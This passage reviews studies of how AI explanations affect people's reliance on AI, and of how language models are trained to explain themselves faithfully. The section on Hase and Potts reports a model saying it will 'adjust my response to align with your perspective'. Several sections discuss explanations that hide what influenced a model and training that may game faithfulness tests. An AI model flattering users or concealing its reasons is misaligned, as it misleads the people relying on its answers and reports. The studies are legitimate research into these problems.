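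Even the rate at which people accept wrong answers needs careful interpretation, because some people would have made the same mistake without the model. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier research, recording each person's own answer first and then counting how often people switch after seeing the model's.

### Tasks where an explanation could help

An explanation can't improve decisions that people already make easily, or that nobody needs to make. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined 53 datasets from research on explanations and looked for three features:

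- The task has a real application, in which people would act on the model's output.
- The inputs are ones that a model could realistically receive.
- The task takes people noticeable effort, or they do it badly.

Only 17 datasets had all three. Commonsense questions about what a waiter does at the end of a meal fail because nobody needs the answer. PUBHEALTH, Kotonya and Toni's dataset of health claims, fails because each input includes a professional fact-check, which wouldn't exist for a new claim. The researchers recommend just four datasets, covering medical evidence, scientific claims, contracts and Indian court cases, where mistakes would also have more serious consequences.

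The model also has to be good enough at the task to be worth consulting, but not so good that it could work alone. Researchers have to recheck this as models improve, because a task that suited such a study in 2024 may no longer be suitable.

In their own experiment, people checked claims about non-disclosure agreements. Adding highlights or influential training examples (the training cases that most affected a prediction) did not improve decisions more than showing the model's prediction and confidence alone. The predictions, with or without explanations, did not let people work faster without making worse decisions. The study did not test free-text rationales, because the dataset has no human-written ones to train a model on.

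### Beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answer 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, and the rest received the AI's answer and its confidence, in most cases with one of these explanations:

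- reasons for the AI's answer only
- reasons for each of the AI's two most probable answers
- an adaptive version, which gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low

For reviews, the explanations were highlights chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote a sentence or two supporting each answer.

In three tasks, no explanation significantly improved people's scores compared with showing them only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw reasons for the answer scored 88%.

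On beer reviews and LSAT questions, reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that explanations made people accept advice regardless of its correctness doesn't hold there. Most people found the AI's mistakes on book reviews easy to spot, and they saw after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to ignore the AI.

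The explanations also had little to add to the AI's confidence. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the less confident half of cases. People spent only about 17 seconds on each review, so the reviews would probably fail the effort test that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues propose. The LSAT questions took about a minute, but the researcher had carefully written a supporting argument for every answer, so even the arguments for wrong answers had few flaws for readers to notice.

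On beer reviews, 53% of participants found the researcher's adaptive highlights helpful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

### Explanations compared with a bare answer

Kim and colleagues compared AI answers with and without free-text explanations. They made up a fictional AI system called Theta and prepared its responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each person answered eight factual questions that each had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was wrong half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

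| Supplied with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what explanations are supposed to do. When people had both explanations and sources, they accepted more wrong answers than with sources alone.

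One reason may be that explanations satisfied people's curiosity too soon. Among people who received a wrong answer, 65% wrote a follow-up question when the answer had no explanation or sources, compared with 28% when it had an explanation.

Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of this difference may exist because careful people click more. Most people who clicked still accepted the wrong answer.

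### Whether text makes checking cheaper

A good explanation might save people some of the time they spend reading sources. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured time and accuracy. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each checked 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The groups received different combinations of ten Wikipedia passages and explanations by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. One group received two explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false.

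| Help provided | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

The rows without ChatGPT's verdict divide the claims the same way, for comparison. Over all claims, people with an explanation scored 74% and people with passages 73%, so the explanation saved about a minute and a half per claim without lowering average accuracy. But someone who copied ChatGPT's verdict every time would have scored 78%. The explanations also did the most harm on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, where people most needed help.

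No group received ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the study can't show how much of this overreliance came from the explanation. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an answer without an explanation can be very persuasive.

Irons and colleagues found a similar trade-off when people checked details that a language model had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the model's answers were wrong. People worked faster with three relevant passages than with the full article, and were about as accurate. Explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more answers and missed more errors. The researchers had instructed the explainer to justify every answer, but some of its explanations gave reasons against a wrong answer instead. People missed more errors even though the study included those explanations.

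### When the evidence is one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from putting the evidence in the same window as the explanation. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight verdicts by a fact-checking system based on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone received the verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that they could click to open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

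One group also received a verdict explanation, which described how the evidence supported the verdict. Another received an uncertainty explanation, which described how agreements and conflicts in the evidence affected the system's certainty. The control group received only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| Measure | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
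|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |

Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. In each group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but it could easily have missed a difference as small as 39% versus 36%.

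People who received the explanations opened fewer documents and made about equally good decisions. This is the best evidence in these studies that textual explanations can reduce the work of checking without making the checking worse. The evidence is indirect, because people may not read a document they open and the paper doesn't compare the time each group took.

Several features of the experiment may have limited overreliance. All but three participants opened some of the evidence, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never followed a link. The explanations also referred to particular parts of the evidence, so a suspicious reader knew where to look. And participants who chose to do more research didn't have to do any, so caution took less effort than it would at work.

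The researchers introduced that choice after a pilot study in which they asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the system. An explanation may have little to add when readers can and do read all the evidence.

The experiment was a hard test for uncertainty explanations because Warren and colleagues balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the certainty percentage could not be used to tell whether a verdict was correct. People still used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. The explanations might have helped them more if the percentage had been more informative.

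People given evidence may still judge it poorly. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess which sources were reliable, treating statistics as a sign of credibility. Participants who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26).

### Contradictions that readers can see

An explanation can expose a wrong answer by contradicting it. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT checked the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When people with only an explanation correctly overruled ChatGPT, they cited a contradiction like this one in 41% of cases. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those instead.

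Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of Theta's 12 explanations of wrong answers. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, 83% of those with consistent explanations, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation, although most people still accepted the answer. The comparison is rough because only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

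Contradictions are an unreliable safeguard because models produce them by accident, and a model that writes better produces fewer of them even when its answer is wrong. In Devasier's experiment, LLaDA-8B often contradicted the wrong verdict it had to justify. Training the model to write more coherent justifications would make them look better, but readers would lose a useful warning unless the training also corrected the verdicts.

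Readers who have the evidence can find errors even in explanations that are internally consistent. For example, if a rationale wrongly says that a bridge opened in 1932, they can check the year against the evidence. In a study by Warren and colleagues, some participants trusted the system less when its explanation did not match the documents.

### Arguing both sides

The two-sided explanations in the study by Si and colleagues reduced overreliance. They raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's usual explanation gave the wrong verdict, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation gave the right one. Since ChatGPT was right more often than not, the two-sided explanations probably lowered accuracy overall, and people who saw them did no better than people given passages.

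Si and colleagues call these explanations contrastive, but the explanations leave readers to find the difference themselves, a problem Miller warned about. For example, when the claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, the supporting explanation repeated that he was third, and the refuting one said he was fifth. Both sounded confident, and a reader without the evidence had no way to choose between them.

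People most often chose the side they found more convincing (42% of cases). In another 27%, both explanations supported the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for one of its assigned sides, and this failure again gave readers useful information.

### Addressing the reader's likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues instead contrasted the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given. In one task, participants chose an exercise for Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training, but the AI suggests pilates. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would also mention that pilates is gentle enough for Natalie and takes place indoors in a group, as she prefers.

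The system finds the contrast in four steps:

1. A scoring model, trained on an expert's choices, selects the best exercise. This is the fact.
2. A second scoring model, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicts their most likely wrong answer. This is the foil.
3. The system compares the two exercises on each criterion, using the expert model's weights.
4. GPT-4 writes up the differences.

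The comparison in the third step is

Δ = w ∘ g(x, fact) − w ∘ g(x, foil),

where g(x, y) lists how well exercise y suits person x on each criterion, w contains the weights, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. A positive entry in Δ favours the AI's suggestion, a negative one favours the foil, and advantages that the two exercises share cancel out.

The 628 participants answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with help, then another 5 alone. The researchers made the AI wrong on 4 of the 14. The table shows accuracy on the last five questions, adjusted for accuracy on the first five, and how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestions.

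| Condition | Later accuracy without help | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% | 59% |

People who received explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted mistake learned significantly more than people who received ordinary explanations, by 0.4 of a question out of five. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had help, at 56% and 58%. Both would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 71% of the time.

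The results only weakly support the idea that an explanation works by addressing the reader's own expectation. Contrasts with a predicted mistake did better than contrasts with a random exercise, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because most of the random exercises were also sensible choices. If people's own expectations were what mattered, contrasts with their actual choice should have worked best, but these did no better than contrasts with a predicted mistake. Contrasts with the actual choice also left people feeling less competent and less free to decide for themselves. Part of the benefit may come from comparing two options.

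The contrastive explanations had little chance to reduce overreliance. Whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers chose an even worse answer as the foil, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and favoured the AI's. The test would be fairer if the foil were sometimes the right answer.

Buçinca and colleagues tested people immediately after the task, so nobody knows how long the learning lasted. They expect people to learn less in work such as hiring, where fewer lessons carry over from one case to the next. A fact-checker who learns when one bridge opened can't apply that to the next bridge, for example, unlike a trainer who learns that pilates improves flexibility and can use that with other clients.

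## Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Self-explanations often leave out what influenced a model, so researchers have tried to train or guide models to write more faithful ones. Because researchers don't have access to a model's true reasons, each method uses a substitute, such as a feature attribution, the model's own criticism of its explanation, or the score on a faithfulness test.

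### Changing the explanation or changing the decision

Suppose the bridge classifier relies on a stored opening date, but its rationales describe comparing the years in the claim and the evidence. To make the two match, training could change the explanation, by teaching the model to write that it used the stored date, or change how the model decides, by teaching it to compare the years.

Either change makes the rationale faithful, and a fact-checker might well prefer a classifier that compares years. But an auditor who wants to know how the existing classifier works learns nothing from a retrained one that decides differently. Training can also raise a test score without improving any explanation. The inserted-word test, for example, can count an explanation as unfaithful only when the insertion changes the label, so a model whose labels seldom change has fewer chances to fail.

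A language model uses the same parameters to produce labels and explanations, so training it on explanations can change its labels even if nobody intends that.

### Attributions as training targets

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* trained models on explanations built from feature attributions. The researchers used two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, on tweets labelled positive or negative, NLI pairs, and news labelled by topic. They blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the predicted label. From this word they built three kinds of explanation: the word alone, the text with the word blanked out, and a counterfactual with a different word in its place. They trained the models on 50,000 such explanations, penalising errors in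 the explanation but not in the label.

An explanation passes the test if editing the text as it describes changes the model's label in a new conversation. The table shows pass rates for the larger model on tweets. The last column gives the pass rates of the training targets, scored on the model before training.

| Explanation | Before training | After training | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
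| Most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Text with that word blanked out | 11.0% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% | 43.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type. The figures in the first two rows are better than they look, because a one-word explanation could have scored at most about 30% on the original model. This limit holds because, with only two labels, blanking out the most influential word should change the label whenever blanking out any other single word does.

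Some of the improvement carried over to new situations. Training raised the larger model's pass rate on tweets from 23.4% to 43.5% when there was no limit on the number of words it could list. Training it to name important words in tweets also raised its scores for the same kind of explanation by 7.2 points on NLI and 4.4 points on news. Improvements in the other two kinds of explanation did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

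Training also changed the models' labels. The researchers report no significant drop in accuracy, but the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it was trained to name important words in news articles. The equivalent training on tweets raised its accuracy on tweets from 71.2% to 78.8%. Since the test uses the trained model's labels, some of the gain in faithfulness may come from labels that depend more heavily on single words. Training on correct labels alone did not produce similar gains, so the explanations in the training data clearly mattered, but they may have worked partly by changing the labels. Testing the model with random words blanked out, both before and after training, would help settle this, because labels that had become more fragile would change more often in that test too.

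### Highlights as a guide

G-TEx, a system that Yuan, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), gives the model a highlight to work from while it writes:

1. Train a language model, T5 or the similar BART, to predict labels only.
2. Use its attention weights, which control how much each word's representation draws on the others, to find important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases.
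3. Link these words in a graph.
4. Add a layer that mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbours in the graph, and train the model to write both a label and an explanation.

The highlights describe the label-only model from step 1. The graph also feeds into the final model's label, so that model may decide differently.

Yuan and colleagues used the inserted-word test and reported their largest gain, 12.2 points, for BART on ComVE, where the model picks the sentence that defies common sense. The table compares this result with T5's best result on e-SNLI. The first column of figures can be calculated from the other two.

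| Model and dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Unfaithful, as a share of those | Unfaithful, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART on ComVE, ordinary training | 77% | 91.1% | 70.5% |
| BART on ComVE, G-TEx | 66% | 87.9% | 58.3% |
| T5 on e-SNLI, ordinary training | 37% | 47.7% | 17.7% |
| T5 on e-SNLI, G-TEx | 30% | 33.3% | 10.1% |

On ComVE, about 10 of the 12 points gained come from labels changing less often, and the explanations themselves hardly improved. On e-SNLI, better explanations account for more than half of the gain. The results also depend on the type of highlight. With pairs of words or phrases, G-TEx raised T5's share of unfaithful inputs on ComVE from 69% to about 77%.

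CLUE, from Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, uses highlights to explain why a fact-checking model is uncertain. It involves no training. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the label probabilities,

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y), summed over all labels y.

The bridge probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 give an entropy of 0.39, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely labels. CLUE then uses the model's attention to find pairs of phrases that connect the claim to either of two evidence passages, or the two passages to each other. GPT-4o marks each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three most important pairs in the prompt, and the model explains how they affect its certainty. A second version also steers the model's attention towards these phrases by multiplying the weight of all other words by 0.01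 in 100 parts of the network.

The researchers tested CLUE by inserting words and correlating the change in entropy with whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. Across three models and two datasets, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.03 for ordinary prompting and between 0.02 and 0.10 for CLUE with steering. CLUE with steering was consistently better, but its explanations still reveal very little about which words affected the model's certainty, and they mentioned only 15% to 44% of the phrase pairs in the prompt.

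Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each claim, one from ordinary prompting and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, which is about the 67% expected from random ranking, since two of the three explanations came from CLUE. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness (73%) and on avoiding redundancy (76%).

CLUE does not change the model's parameters, but it can change the model's decision. Before the model generates its verdict, CLUE adds the phrase pairs to the prompt and, in the second version, also steers the model's attention. The verdict may therefore differ from the one whose uncertainty CLUE measured.

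### Rewriting the explanation after the answer

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, fix the model's answer first so that refining the explanation cannot change it. The model then explains the answer, receives feedback and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. The feedback is either the model's own written critique or a list of the five input words that mattered most for the answer. The table shows how often explanations failed the inserted-word test when an insertion had changed the answer, averaged over four small models and three datasets.

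| Explanation | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 attempts | 49.7% |
| Rewritten after a written critique | 47.6% |
| Rewritten after a word list from the model itself | 37.2% |
| Rewritten after a word list from attention weights | 36.0% |

These gains must come from the explanations, but an inserted word that changed the answer is likely to be among the five listed as most important, so an explanation that repeats the list will usually pass the test. The explanations also grew longer with each round, which makes the test easier to pass because it has no penalty for irrelevant mentions. Length can't account for the whole gain, since written critiques produced much longer explanations than the word lists did but a smaller gain.

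### Rewarding the right mentions

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers and explanations that earn a reward. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an inserted word or phrase that changed the answer, or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on a dataset not used in training.

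In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose to more than 0.66, but the models were still poor at mentioning the influential words in their explanations. A model may therefore leave out an influence it can identify when asked.

If the reward taught a general habit of disclosure, a model trained to report the influence of random words should also report the influence of a user's opinion. Llama did so to some extent, but training it on opinions did not help it report the influence of random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

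The reward could also lead the model to change its decisions. Training measures each insertion's influence using the current model's answers, so a model that ignored every insertion and mentioned none would earn the full reward. The high correlations rule out this extreme, because there would be nothing to correlate, but they don't rule out a partial shift in how easily insertions change the answers. Cheah and colleagues checked for two other shortcuts, shortening explanations and copying the prompt, and concluded that neither explained the gains.

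### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as a training signal. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and record the model's chain of thought and answer. A second model, the simulator, reads both and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the others less likely.

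In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a doughnut that their husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still answered no, but the simulator could now correctly predict that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion.

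The main score, the G-mean, is √(sensitivity × specificity). Sensitivity is the share of answers changed by a cue that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it identifies as unchanged. Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. When Hase and Potts ran a simulator that saw the answer but not the reasoning, its score stayed about the same after training. This is good evidence that training changed the reasoning rather than the answers, and the other methods would benefit from a similar check.

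For more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The same check shows that, on legal questions and one of two sets of ethical questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning.

A chain of thought also influences the answer that follows it. A model that has learned to write that it will defer to the user may then defer because it wrote that. The explanation would be accurate, but training would have partly created the process described.

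Training on six cues improved performance on other cues of the same kind, but not on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. In one comparison, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Training on cues did not help with general changes to the question, and training on general changes did not help with cues. The models seem to have learned to disclose only particular kinds of influence.

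### Whether a gain on one test carries over to others

A gain on one faithfulness test is more convincing if scores on other tests also improve. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do well on one test and then evaluated them on the others. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and scored them on the chosen test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

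Four of the tests alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless symbols. A fifth makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and checks whether the answer changes. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so it was used only for evaluation. The table counts improvements across three small models, two datasets and both kinds of training.

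| Test used for training | Tests used for evaluation | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the text | Altering it in other ways | 96 of 144 |
| Altering the text | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Altering the text, and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

If training had no effect on the other tests, about half of the cases would improve by chance. The tests therefore have something in common, but the gains were small, averaging about 0.02 for preference training on scales that run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

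Some tests also reward opposite behavior, since a model scores well by changing its answer when a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, but by keeping its answer when the reasoning is reworded. A model that depended on the exact wording of its reasoning would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases.

This training can also change the model's decisions. Most of these tests give higher scores when answers depend on the written reasoning, so a model can improve its score by following its reasoning more closely. On science questions, average accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points, so many answers must have changed.

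*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained models to prefer explanations that rely on the same input words as the answer, according to a feature attribution method. The gains carried over to other subject areas but not to other attribution methods. The models apparently learned what the method used in training measures, and different methods measure different things.

### Testing the tests where the cause is known

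Tests of faithfulness could agree because they share a flaw, so *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* checks them on cases where researchers have supplied the reason for the model's answer. The researchers give one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should give the matching explanation the higher score.

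The table shows how often five tests did so for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on simple facts and on questions that need several steps. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Inserting a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
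| Rewording it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

No test did significantly better than guessing on multi-step questions. On simple facts, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen but favoured the wrong explanation 72% of the time for Gemma. Training Gemma to score well on that test could easily make its explanations less faithful.

The inserted-word test scored 0.00 everywhere, probably because of ties. It gives only a pass or a fail, and a tie counts as a failure to pick the right explanation. The explanations were written in advance, so presumably neither one in a pair mentioned the randomly inserted word, and both received the same score. The 0.00 is therefore not evidence that the test favors unfaithful explanations, and we can learn little from the benchmark about the test behind the gains for G-TEx and for Wang and Atanasova's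 method.

The known cause is also less certain than it sounds. The researchers supplied most of the false facts in the prompt and checked whether each edited model assigned the matching explanation a higher probability than the other one. It nearly always did for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France". In the analogy task, one copy of the model receives false information about capitals, but "France" is the right answer whether the model treats Paris as the capital or just as a city in France. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which fact the model used, and a test may not be at fault when it picks the "wrong" explanation.
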